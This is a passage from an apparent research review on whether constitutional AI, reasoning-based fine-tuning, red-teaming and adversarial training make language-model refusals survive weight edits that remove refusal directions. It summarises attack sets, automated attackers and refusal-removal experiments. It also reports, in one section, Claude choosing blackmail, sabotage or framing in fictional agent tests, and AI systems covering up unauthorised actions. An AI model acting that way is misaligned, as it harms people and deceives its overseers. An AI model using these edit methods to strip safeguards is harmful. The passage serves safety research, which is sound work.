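The other half of the argument is that principles tie refusal to general reasoning, so an attacker who removes refusal also damages reasoning. The original constitutional AI procedure gives only weak grounds for expecting this, because SFT on the revised answers trains the model to produce the objection whether or not it internally reasons from a principle.

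Ordinary safety training does not seem to create the tie either. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the output of each attention head in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Probes for telling safe from unsafe content were nearly 100% accurate in every layer. Those for telling true from false answers to reasoning questions did little better than chance in the first 11 layers and reached just over 60% in later layers.

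Hu and colleagues then disabled the 10% of heads in those 11 layers that had the best reasoning probes. Accuracy on reasoning fell to chance, about 50%, while accuracy on safety stayed near 100%. They conclude that refusals don't rely on reasoning, and report that standard tests of both abilities supported this conclusion.

The probes alone would not establish this, because they measure whether a model's activations separate safe content from unsafe, and Zhao and colleagues found that a model can detect harm without refusing. The reasoning probes' accuracy was also low to begin with, so it could not fall far. The result still fits the rest of the evidence on ordinary safety training, in which refusal is usually easy to separate from most useful abilities.

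An experiment on models whose refusals had already been edited out gives another view of the same separation. Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, took four such models and prompted them to criticise and revise their own answers, without any training. The table gives the share of 90 harmful requests that received a harmful answer:

| Edited model | First answer | Revised answer |
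|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 46.7% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.9% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.1% | 56.7% |

So after the edits, at least three of the models kept much of their ability to judge whether an answer was harmful. Qwen often failed to notice the harm, either because of the edit or because it was worse at this to begin with. The instructions also contributed, since they told the models to refuse if the question itself was harmful. But whoever edited the weights can leave the instructions out, so they offer no protection against that person. To deepen refusal, constitutional AI would have to train the model to use its judgment of harm without a prompt, in a way that an edit could not easily disconnect.

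### Training on the reasons themselves

Including reasoning in the training examples connects it to refusal more directly. Hu and colleagues wrote a dataset in which the model thinks through a request before answering. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 2 7B on safety examples with and without this reasoning. Attacks using several kinds of misleading prompt succeeded an average of 26.0% of the time without the reasoning and 7.6% with it. The model's average score on ordinary tasks was about the same in both cases.

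But the model's refusals were still not fully tied to its reasoning. In some of the remaining failures it reasoned correctly but gave an unsafe answer, and in others it reasoned badly but answered safely. These mismatches made up about 15% of failures.

Their remedy, alignment-weighted DPO, trains on the two parts separately. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and an AI judge scores the harmfulness of the reasoning and of the final answer. If the preferred and rejected responses differ by $d_{\text{reasoning}}$ and $d_{\text{answer}}$ on these scores, the loss is

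$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{d_{\text{reasoning}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reasoning}} + d_{\text{answer}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}}{d_{\text{reasoning}} + d_{\text{answer}}}$$

where each $\mathcal{L}$ on the right is the ordinary DPO loss for that part. If the responses differ by one point in their reasoning and three in their answers, the answer gets three-quarters of the weight. Hu and colleagues report better resistance to misleading prompts, with little loss of ability. The loss does nothing to make the answer depend on the reasoning, though. It can make both parts safer and leave them as loosely connected as before.

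### Three ways to train the same models

Nguyen and colleagues used data from Hu and colleagues to compare plain SFT, SFT with reasons and ORPO. They used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts for both kinds of SFT. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so they used a different set of 11,179 prompts for it. The comparison between the two kinds of SFT is therefore cleaner than the comparison of either with ORPO.

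The table gives each model's rate of unsafe answers on two sets of harmful requests and its rate of over-refusal:

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak (2,000 requests) | StrongREJECT (420 requests) | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasons | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
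| | SFT with reasons | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | SFT with reasons | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Adding reasons made the models, especially Gemma, better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It helped much less on WildJailbreak, whose requests are disguised and unlike those in the training data. ORPO did better there in all three models.

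Training with reasons gave the models a distinct refusal direction. In Llama and Qwen, it also made the refusal signal grow gradually from layer to layer, whereas after SFT or ORPO the signal peaked partway through the network and then declined.

The size of a signal does not show what the answer depends on, so this is not enough to conclude that refusal spread more deeply through the network. Nguyen and colleagues tested what refusal depends on by swapping activations between harmful and harmless prompts, one component at a time. In Llama trained with reasons, the MLP in layer 31 had an effect of 0.90 on refusal, far more than the strongest attention head had after plain SFT (0.33, working against refusal). In Gemma, refusal was less evenly spread after training with reasons than after plain SFT or ORPO. In Qwen, MLPs still dominated, but the one in layer 31 now worked against refusal.

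Training with reasons therefore changed how these models refuse without spreading refusal over more components. In Llama and Gemma, it seems to have concentrated refusal in fewer components. That counts against the idea that reasoned refusals are harder to edit out because they involve more components, although nobody has tried removing these particular components by editing the weights.

There is also no clear sign that training with reasons entangles refusal more strongly with general abilities. Adding the refusal direction to Llama's activations at moderate strength lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 31.5% to 24.5% after training with reasons, and from 35.5% to 16.5% after plain SFT. If reasons had strengthened the entanglement, we would expect a larger loss with reasons than with plain SFT. However, the test is crude because guessing on its multiple-choice questions gives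 about 25%, so a model could score 24.5% after losing nearly everything it knew. The experiment also strengthened refusal, whereas an attacker would remove it.

The comparison included neither constitutional AI nor online reinforcement learning. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning itself makes the refusals distinct. If so, the original constitutional method might not produce such refusals, because its SFT examples contain an objection but no reasoning before it.

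### New situations and edited weights

The best evidence for teaching reasons concerns whether good behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in training, not how deeply refusals are embedded in the weights. Kutasov and colleagues studied fictional scenarios in which Claude, acting as an autonomous agent, could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%.

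The researchers then added instructions that encouraged ethical reflection, generated new answers to such scenarios, and removed the instructions before training. Claude behaved well in both sets of examples, but in the new set it also explained its ethical reasons. Training on the new set lowered the rate to about 3%. The explanations appeared in the visible answers, since hidden reasoning was switched off.

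A much smaller dataset worked as well and was less like the test. In it, Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma but does not face the dilemma itself. The final rewriting step, done with the constitution in view, was crucial, and without it the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though they were not written to address blackmail.

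Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team seven months later, Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic. *Interpretability team priorities update* finds that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

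The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious approach, training on scenarios like those in the test, generalised poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved elsewhere far more often than Opus 4.5. Even Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, which suggests that it had not fully taken on the character. Teaching reasons seems to help on the tests Anthropic tried, without solving the general problem.

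We can't infer much about weight edits from either account. Generalisation is how a model behaves in new situations with its weights unchanged, whereas an edit changes the weights themselves. A model could generalise well because different situations all trigger one internal signal. If model A from the earlier example produced (3, 3) in response to blackmail, sabotage and wifi hacking, it would generalise perfectly, but removing the diagonal would disable all three refusals at once. A model with a separate signal for each might fail to refuse a new kind of harm but keep more of its refusals after that edit.

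Kutasov and colleagues tested one kind of weight change. They trained a smaller Claude model on documents about the constitution and then ran reinforcement learning, and the improvement from the documents lasted through the second stage. This matters to developers who worry that later training will erode earlier training. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the weights in much the same direction as the documents had, while someone trying to remove refusals would push them the opposite way.

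### The missing experiment

Maiya and colleagues come closest to testing whether constitutional training goes deep in an open-weight model. For DPO, a larger model with a constitution in its prompt wrote the preferred answers, and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones without the constitution. The researchers then had the trained model write about its own character and hold conversations with itself, and used SFT to train it on that text.

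They tested depth by trying to talk the models out of character, for example by telling them to ignore any role-play and answer naturally. The trained personalities generally held up better than ones created by a prompt or by steering activations. They also had the original model write the first reply in a conversation, then checked whether the trained model returned to character in the next reply. A classifier's score for recognising the right personality (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.79 after DPO alone to 0.95 after the full training in Llama, and from 0.66 to 0.86 in Qwen.

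These tests measure personality rather than refusal, and they don't change the weights. Neither Bai and colleagues nor Zhang tried to edit refusals out of their constitutional models, and nobody appears to have published such a test of any open-weight model trained by constitutional AI. There is therefore no direct evidence for or against the claim that the method embeds refusals deeper.

Editing Maiya and colleagues' models would not fully settle the question, because they were built from chat models that already refused harmful requests. Any refusals that survived might come from the original developers' training. For a fair test, researchers could train two copies of one pretrained model on the same harmful requests, one with stock refusals and the other by constitutional AI, until both refused equally often. They could then apply the same edits to both and compare how many refusals and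 how much ability each had left. A third copy, trained on varied refusals that give no reasons, would help separate the effect of the wording from that of the principles.

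## Iterative red-teaming and adversarial training

Constitutional AI uses harmful prompts that people and other models wrote in advance, whereas iterative red-teaming looks for new ones after each round of training. When this search is automatic and runs as part of the training, researchers usually call it adversarial training.

The attackers in iterative red-teaming almost always write prompts, and training rewards the model for refusing more of those prompts. No part of the training rewards refusals that survive a change to the weights, so any resistance to weight edits would be a side effect. People understandably expect repeated rounds to deepen refusals, because if a model refuses only when a request contains alarming words, a rewording will eventually get through, and the next round has to teach the model something less superficial.

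### From crowdworkers to automated rounds

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 crowdworkers to talk to an AI assistant and make it behave badly. At each turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train a preference model that scores replies for harmlessness, so the same conversations exposed failures and produced training data. The workers made 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

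Anthropic used the preference model as the reward for RLHF and for rejection sampling, in which the model writes 16 replies and the software shows only the two that score as least harmful. The workers then attacked the resulting models. Larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while size made little difference to the other kinds. The rejection-sampling models were the hardest to attack at every size, though they tended to avoid harm by being evasive.

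That result shows why it is risky to infer how deeply refusals are embedded from how well a system resists prompts. Rejection sampling only ranks finished replies, and the language model that wrote them was not trained on the workers' choices, so anyone with its weights could skip the ranking.

Human red-teaming is also slow, and its coverage depends on who takes part. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Meta researchers automated the process a year later. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, started with two copies of a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model and about 1,700 attack prompts written by people. One copy became the attacker and the other the target. Each round went as follows:

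1. The attacker writes variations on prompts that worked in the previous round.
2. The target answers them, and two reward models score each answer for safety and helpfulness.
3. The attacker trains on the prompts that drew unsafe answers.
4. The target trains, by SFT, on those of its own answers that scored well on both measures.

The target model is trained on its own good answers, so a prompt that produces only bad ones never trains it directly. This was a problem in the first round, when good answers were scarce. So Ge and colleagues temporarily added a safety warning to the prompts and kept the better answers this produced.

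The table gives the share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer, according to the safety reward model:

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Held-out prompts like the original ones | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| A separate set from Anthropic | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's own new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

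More than half of the improvement came in the first round, and the fourth added about a point or less on the first two sets. The reward model probably overstates the improvement, since it also selected the training data. Human annotators found a smaller drop on the held-out prompts, from 17.2% to 8.0%.

Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the attacker no longer found enough failures to train on. The target may still have had many weaknesses, because an attacker that varies its own past successes can stop producing new kinds of attack well before it has found them all. Ge and colleagues expected that further progress would need outside attacks or human testers.

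### Training the attacker and the model together

In more recent work, the attacker and the defender learn at the same time. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model to play both roles. The attacker disguises a harmful request or makes a harmless one look suspicious, the defender replies, and a classifier determines which role won. The training includes harmless requests because a defender that faced only harmful ones could win by refusing everything.

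A result from game theory motivates the design. Let $r$ be the score of a reply, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A, y_D)\big]$$

Here $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ are the attacker's and defender's strategies, $y_A$ is the attacker's prompt and $y_D$ is the defender's reply. Suppose an unsafe reply scores below zero and a bare refusal scores exactly zero. If some prompt drew an unsafe reply, the attacker would switch to it and push the score below zero. The defender would then do better by refusing, so the two strategies would not be in equilibrium. A defender at equilibrium therefore replies safely to every possible prompt.

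Real training may not reach an equilibrium, and "safely" means whatever the reward model scores as safe. A more basic limit for the question of depth is that the attacker in this game can only choose prompts, so the guarantee would no longer hold once someone edited the defender's weights.

Self-play helped, but training on a fixed set of attacks achieved much of the same improvement. On one set of disguised harmful requests, attacks on Qwen2.5 14B succeeded 74.2% of the time before training, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play. Training on fixed attacks therefore gave nearly two-thirds of the improvement seen with self-play. An automated attacker that plans over several turns of conversation still succeeded against the self-play model 66% of the time, down from 76%.

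Self-play did make the attacker's attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, use separate models for the attacker and defender instead, because they argue that a model capable of writing harmful attacks is necessarily an unsafe defender. They also avoid giving the two models exactly opposite rewards, since the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish. Their attacker wins only by getting the defender to answer a harmful request or deflect a harmless one.

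They also trained a defender against an attacker that had learned the required format but never got better at attacking. The table compares the success of three sets of prepared attacks on Qwen2.5 7B:

| Attack set | Original model | Fixed attacker | Attacker trained too |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| Do Anything Now | 36.3% | 15.0% | 10.3% |

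Again, most of the benefit did not depend on the attacker improving. Letting the attacker improve halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. Comparing only the first and last columns would therefore overstate the effect of iteration.

Paulus and colleagues then ran new attacks that adapted to the finished model. Success rates for two methods that write readable prompts fell from 45.0% and 48.8% against the original model to 7.2% and 10.0%. A method that searches for strings of odd-looking text still worked 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%. The defence was strongest against readable attacks, the only kind used in training. The training also made at least one model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer fewer harmless requests, with its response rate on one set falling from 98.8% to 69.9%.

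One of the models Liu and colleagues trained was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals already removed. Its refusal rate on one set of plainly harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 84.6%, so a model can relearn refusal after losing it. They tracked its behaviour but not its activations, so it is unclear whether training rebuilt the old refusal direction or produced a new one. A rebuilt direction would suggest that training tends to arrive at the same mechanism even when it has to start again.

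### A general rule or a collection of patches

A model could pass each round of red-teaming by learning what makes requests harmful, or by learning to refuse anything that resembles the attacks it has seen. Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Game*, tested how far the lesson travels. They fine-tuned three models to refuse 47 adversarial prompts and tried 2,999 others. For each test prompt $x$, they measured the distance to the nearest training prompt,

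$$z(x) = \min_{q}\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(q)\|$$

where $q$ ranges over the 47 training prompts and $\phi$ turns a prompt into a list of numbers taken from the original model's activations. They then fitted a curve to the refusal rate at each distance. The last two columns give the levels at the near and far ends of that curve:

| Model | Refused before training | Refused after | Nearest prompts, after | Farthest prompts, after |
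|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9% | 80.8% | 100% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.1% | 85.6% | 96% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.5% | 73.6% | 87% | 26% |

The large average gains from 47 examples overstate how well the training generalised, because Wang and colleagues picked 2,116 of the test prompts for their similarity to the training prompts, to make sure they had enough data on similar prompts. On the attacks least similar to the training prompts, two of the three models refused only about a quarter.

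The size of the drop depends on the distance measure. The table uses the measure with the strongest effect, while one based only on the last token showed a drop from 89% to 49% in Llama. The curves also show the refusal rate after training rather than the increase, so the models may already have been less inclined to refuse some of the distant prompts. Still, the decline appeared in all three model families, and the models' general knowledge barely changed.

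If lessons are this local, the number of rounds needed depends on how far each patch reaches. Wang and colleagues work this out for a toy game. An evaluator has $p$ attacks spaced evenly around a circle and uses one per round. The trainer patches each attack as it arrives, and a patch also covers everything within a distance $\varepsilon$. In each round the trainer can add one more patch by taking a known attack and shifting it by a multiple of $1/q$ of the circle. Whether these extra patches are any use depends on a threshold:

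$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{\gcd(p,q)}{pq}$$

With five attacks and shifts of a third of the circle, the threshold is 1/15 of the circle. If patches reach less than this distance, the shifted copies never cover an attack that the trainer hasn't seen, and fixing all five attacks takes five rounds. If they reach slightly farther, three rounds are enough. Language is not a circle, but the example shows how a red-teaming loop can look productive in every round and still be patching failures one at a time.

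*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports more hopeful results. It breaks down attacks from 32 papers, published over two years, into a dictionary of basic skills. New attacks were largely recombinations of a few older skills, and the dictionary explained them better as it covered more skills. Training on varied combinations of skills substantially improved resistance to unseen attacks, including multi-turn attacks, and kept over-refusal low. Adding data alone was not enough; the training had to cover more skills.

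These findings fit together quite well if each training example protects only against attacks close to it, as Wang and colleagues found. A set of 47 prompts then leaves most of the space uncovered, while a set that combines many known techniques puts an example near most of what attackers are likely to try. A model could therefore do well on unseen attacks without having learned a general rule. An attack that uses a skill missing from the dictionary would better test whether it has learned one.

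Even a general rule would not necessarily make refusals harder to remove by editing the weights. The rule could determine which prompts trigger the refusal signal without changing the signal itself.

### Inside a model during adversarial training

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, looked for such changes in the signal. They trained the pretrained Mistral 7B with R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), a method that the developers of the HarmBench safety test introduced in 2024. R2D2 keeps a pool of attacks and, as training proceeds, keeps re-optimising some of them against the current model. Its loss has three parts:

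$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}}$$

The clean part is ordinary SFT on helpful conversations. The "away" part makes the harmful answer to an attack less likely, and the "toward" part makes a fixed refusal more likely. For comparison, Lan and colleagues trained another copy of the model by SFT on the same conversations, without attacks.

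They saved both models at several points. Most of the attack figures in the table come from a fixed set of attacks, which makes the checkpoints comparable. The third column gives the results of attacks made afresh for that checkpoint:

| Training step | R2D2, fixed attacks that succeeded | R2D2, fresh attacks that succeeded | R2D2, safe prompts refused | SFT, fixed attacks that succeeded | SFT, safe prompts refused |
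|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50.5% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 0% | not tested | 100% | 57.0% | 8.0% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 58.8% | 7.6% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 57.8% | 7.6% |

The perfect scores at steps 50 and 100 are much less impressive because the model also refused every safe prompt in the test. At step 50, it gave no useful answer to any of 60 everyday requests. By step 500, it was clearly helpful on 25% of them, but attacks were working again. Fresh attacks succeeded more than twice as often as the fixed ones, so a developer who reused an old set of attacks would have badly overestimated the model's robustness.

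To study the refusal signal, Lan and colleagues computed the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts at many layers and token positions. They treated each difference as a candidate direction, discarded those whose removal noticeably changed the model's predictions on safe prompts, and ranked the rest by how well they controlled refusal. In the R2D2 model, the best direction was in layer 23 or 24 up to training step 100. By step 250 it was in layer 0, the first layer.

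This is a large move, but layer position gives little protection by itself. The SFT model made the same move by step 50 and was much easier to attack. The late-layer signal did not necessarily vanish, either. Late directions could still separate harmful prompts from safe ones, but they became less usable under the rule about safe prompts. That might mean refusal had become more entangled with ordinary behaviour, which would help a defender, but if so, plain SFT produced the same entanglement sooner.

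The effective rank of the averaged differences, a measure similar to stable rank, is more relevant. If resisting attacks required spreading refusal over more directions, the effective rank should have been higher when the model was robust. It stayed near 1.24 throughout, whether fixed attacks succeeded 0% or 25% of the time, and it was about the same in the SFT model, where they succeeded more than half the time. R2D2 apparently did not become more robust by using more directions.

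By step 500, the main directions had rotated by up to 42.6 degrees in the robust R2D2 model, less than the maximum of 53.3 degrees in the SFT model.

However, Lan and colleagues averaged over all the harmful prompts before computing the rank, so the measure can miss differences between requests. It would miss them in model B from the earlier example, because averaging that model's two signals leaves a single direction. A flat effective rank therefore rules out some kinds of spreading, but not the kind in model B.

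R2D2 may also be unusually poorly suited to spreading refusal out, because it trains the model towards the same fixed refusal for every attack. According to Labunets, refusals with identical openings pull the network in one shared direction. A training loop that answered each attack with a differently worded refusal might spread refusal out more, but nobody seems to have tried this.

In the causal test, Lan and colleagues removed the best direction from the step-500 model, which surprisingly made it refuse more. The success rate of fixed attacks fell from 25.0% to 0.3%, and removing three directions at the same layer brought it to zero. But the model then refused 96.8% of safe prompts, and the share of everyday requests on which it was clearly helpful fell from 25% to 3.3%. This direction seems closer to one that suppresses refusal. It is not an ordinary refusal direction, whose removal makes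 a model comply, so the experiment can't show whether R2D2 made the usual kind of edit harder.

At step 50, removing three directions ended refusals of safe prompts altogether, but all of the answers were empty or nonsensical.

### Attacking the activations during training

Latent adversarial training seems a more natural way to protect refusal from edits because it attacks the activations directly. Instead of looking for a bad prompt, the training procedure looks for the small disturbance to a hidden layer that does the most damage, and trains the model to answer properly anyway:

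$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the part of the network before the disturbance $\delta_i$, $g$ is the part after it, $\theta$ is all the weights, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance. $L$ is the loss for input $x_i$, whose correct answer is $y_i$. A related method, embedding-space adversarial training, disturbs the numbers that represent the tokens before they reach the first layer.

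Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, applied each method to the chat version of Llama 2 7B. They expected the disturbances to scatter the refusal signal. To check, they took the differences in activations between harmful and harmless prompts and split them into perpendicular components, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. They also removed each model's own refusal direction from its activations and gave it 520 harmful requests:

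| Version of Llama 2 7B | First component | Second component | Refusals left after removal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Embedding-space training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

Contrary to expectation, latent adversarial training concentrated about 74% of the variation in two components, compared with 54% in the original model.

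The paper calls this encoding "concentrated", but the researchers' earlier forum post about the same experiment described it as more distributed. Both descriptions are defensible. The second component grew from about 5% to 20%, so the model relied less heavily on a single component. But the first component also grew, and everything outside the top two shrank from about 46% to 26%. "Concentrated" is the better description for an attacker who removes one direction, because the first component's share probably matters most in that case.

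The post and the paper describe the latent-trained model as both more robust and more vulnerable because they draw on two different results. When Abbas and colleagues used the same direction on all three models, the latent-trained model kept the most refusals. But the direction computed from the latent-trained model was the most damaging, whichever of the three models it was used on. Anyone who has downloaded a model can compute that model's own direction, so the comparison in the table is the one that matters for open weights.

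That comparison is weak evidence that latent adversarial training made matters worse. The gap between 16.9% and 20.4% is 18 requests out of 520 and could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the training didn't help.

The gain from embedding-space training is too large to be explained by chance in which requests were sampled, and it is the most encouraging result here for the view that adversarial training deepens refusal. It also fits the idea that the number of directions matters. If the percentages are shares of the total squared length, the stable rank is 1 divided by the first component's share. It is about 2.3 for embedding-space training, 2.0 for the original and a little under 1.9 for latent adversarial training, the same order as the refusals left after removal. However, three versions of one model are weak evidence, and the differences in stable rank are small.

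The 38.1% may reflect a general increase in the model's tendency to refuse. A model that refuses more of everything will also have more refusals left after an edit, and the removal test used only harmful requests, so it could not rule this out. Adversarial training can have this effect. When Liu and colleagues applied a later version of latent adversarial training to Llama 3.1 8B, it nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the share of harmless, alarming-sounding requests that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

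## How much refusal released models keep after weight edits

Researchers built most of the adversarially trained models described so far for their own experiments. To test whether the training developers use makes refusals durable, researchers edit the weights of released models and compare how many refusals remain. The claim that multi-stage training spreads refusal more widely comes from one such comparison. These comparisons take little compute but are hard to interpret, because two released models almost never differ only in how their developers taught them to refuse.

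### Eight edited models

In the 2025 comparison, Young applied the same kind of edit to eight chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Young then gave each edited model 100 harmful prompts and counted refusals by searching the responses for stock phrases. The last column gives the first-token KL divergence on harmless requests.

| Model | Training, as Young labels it | Refusals left, of 100 | Divergence |
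|---|---|---:|---:|
| Zephyr 7B | DPO only | 2 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek 7B | SFT, RLHF | 16 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | SFT, DPO | 16 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT, RLHF, DPO | 24 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 8B | SFT, RLHF | 25 | 0.21 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | SFT, RLHF | 25 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SFT, RLHF | 42 | 1.65 |
| StableLM 2 12B | SFT, DPO | 54 | 1.61 |

Young's suggestion depends on the contrast between Zephyr and models such as Llama and Yi. Without Zephyr, there is little sign that more training stages help models keep refusals. Llama is the only model with three labelled stages, and it kept 24 refusals. The four models labelled SFT and RLHF kept 27 on average, while the two labelled SFT and DPO kept 16 and 54, an average of 35. The most resistant model in the table, StableLM 2, had no RLHF.

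Some of the gaps could also be chance, because Young edited each model only once. From the ten repeated edits in the 2026 study, Young put the run-to-run standard deviation of residual refusal at 9.2 points. For the difference between two models, each edited once, the standard deviation is

$$9.2 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 13 \text{ points}$$

so a gap of up to about 26 points could be chance. Zephyr is 22 points below Llama and 23 below Yi. The two studies used somewhat different edits, and refusal rates probably vary less when they are close to zero, so Zephyr's 2 may well be a real difference. The gap between 16 and 25 is much less convincing.

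### What the developers did

The label "DPO only" is wrong for Zephyr. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) applied SFT to the pretrained Mistral 7B, using about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, and then applied DPO. When they tried DPO without SFT, the model failed to learn from the feedback. Zephyr therefore went through two stages, as Mistral and StableLM 2 did according to Young's labels, and the table contains no DPO-only model.

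Zephyr's purpose matters more than its number of training stages. Tunstall and colleagues wanted a helpful model and did not consider safety. They filtered the SFT dialogues to favour helpful responses, and GPT-4 chose the preferred answers by rating qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. Neither stage was designed to teach refusal, so Zephyr may have had few refusals to lose. Young mentions in the same paper that Zephyr's developers had no explicit safety aims, but the inference about multi-stage training does not account for this.

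StableLM 2 is nearly the opposite case. Stability AI's download page for the model, *StableLM 2 12B Chat*, lists SFT data, preference data for DPO and two safety datasets, one of them internal, but no reinforcement learning stage. The models with the fewest and the most refusals left therefore had the same two kinds of training, SFT and DPO, but only StableLM 2's developer added safety data. The amount of safety data could explain the results for these two models at least as well as the number of stages.

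Yi's label is also doubtful. *Yi* (2024), 01.AI's report on the original Yi models, describes only supervised training on fewer than 10,000 dialogues, with safety examples and simulated attacks mixed in. The company built software that could run RLHF and DPO, but the report does not say it used either on the chat models. For the later version that Young tested, *Yi 1.5 9B* mentions fine-tuning on three million samples but not RLHF. Arditi and colleagues also classed Yi among the models whose developers relied on fine-tuning for safety. If they are right, Yi had one kind of training and kept as many refusals as Llama, which had three.

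"SFT and RLHF" also leaves out how Qwen3 8B was trained. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the smaller Qwen3 models first learned to imitate larger models' answers. They then generated their own answers and learned to match a larger model's probabilities for each token. The larger model may have gone through many training stages, but the smaller one does not necessarily store refusal in the same way.

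### Counting what was there before

The 2025 table has no refusal rates for the original models, so it cannot separate a model that lost most of its refusals from one that had few. A better measure is the share of the original refusals that survive:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{prompts refused both before and after the edit}}{\text{prompts refused before the edit}}$$

Suppose one model refuses 10 of 100 prompts before the edit and 2 of those 10 afterwards, while another refuses all 100 before and 24 afterwards. The table would show 2 and 24, even though the models kept nearly the same share of their refusals (20% and 24%). These starting rates are hypothetical, but Zephyr's training makes a low rate plausible for that model.

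The keyword counts cause a separate problem, because they include answers that merely carry a warning. Young's check against a trained classifier used 150 responses from edited versions of each of six models. Converted to refusal rates, the results were:

| Edited model | Refusals found by keywords | Refusals found by the classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.7% | 15.3% |
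| Mistral 7B | 23.3% | 0.7% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 20.7% | 0.7% |
| Zephyr 7B | 14.7% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Qwen2.5, which had looked like one of the most resistant models, had no refusals left according to the classifier. It was apparently adding warnings to answers it gave anyway. Zephyr no longer had the lowest refusal rate by either method, as Llama had slightly fewer refusals by keywords, and Qwen2.5, Mistral and Yi all did by the classifier. The difference between 2.7% and 0.7% is only three responses, so this does not show that Zephyr was more resistant than Mistral or Yi. But the contrast that suggested a benefit from extra stages has largely disappeared.

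The classifier can make mistakes too, and Young did not compare it with human labels. The check also left out Qwen3 and StableLM 2, so StableLM 2's 54 refusals could be real resistance, leftover warnings, or a mix of both.

Young's 2026 study also tested Qwen2.5 7B, using a different AI judge and five kinds of edit. The model still refused between 4.7% and 52.6% of harmful prompts, depending on the edit. Because the same trained model can look very resistant or hardly resistant, a single refusal count for each model is a poor basis for ranking training methods.

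### Loss of ability as a sign of entanglement

In the 2025 comparison, the two models that kept the most refusals also had by far the largest divergences. Across all eight models, the correlation between remaining refusals and divergence was 0.87. Young took the range of divergences as a sign that some architectures couple safety and general abilities more tightly than others.

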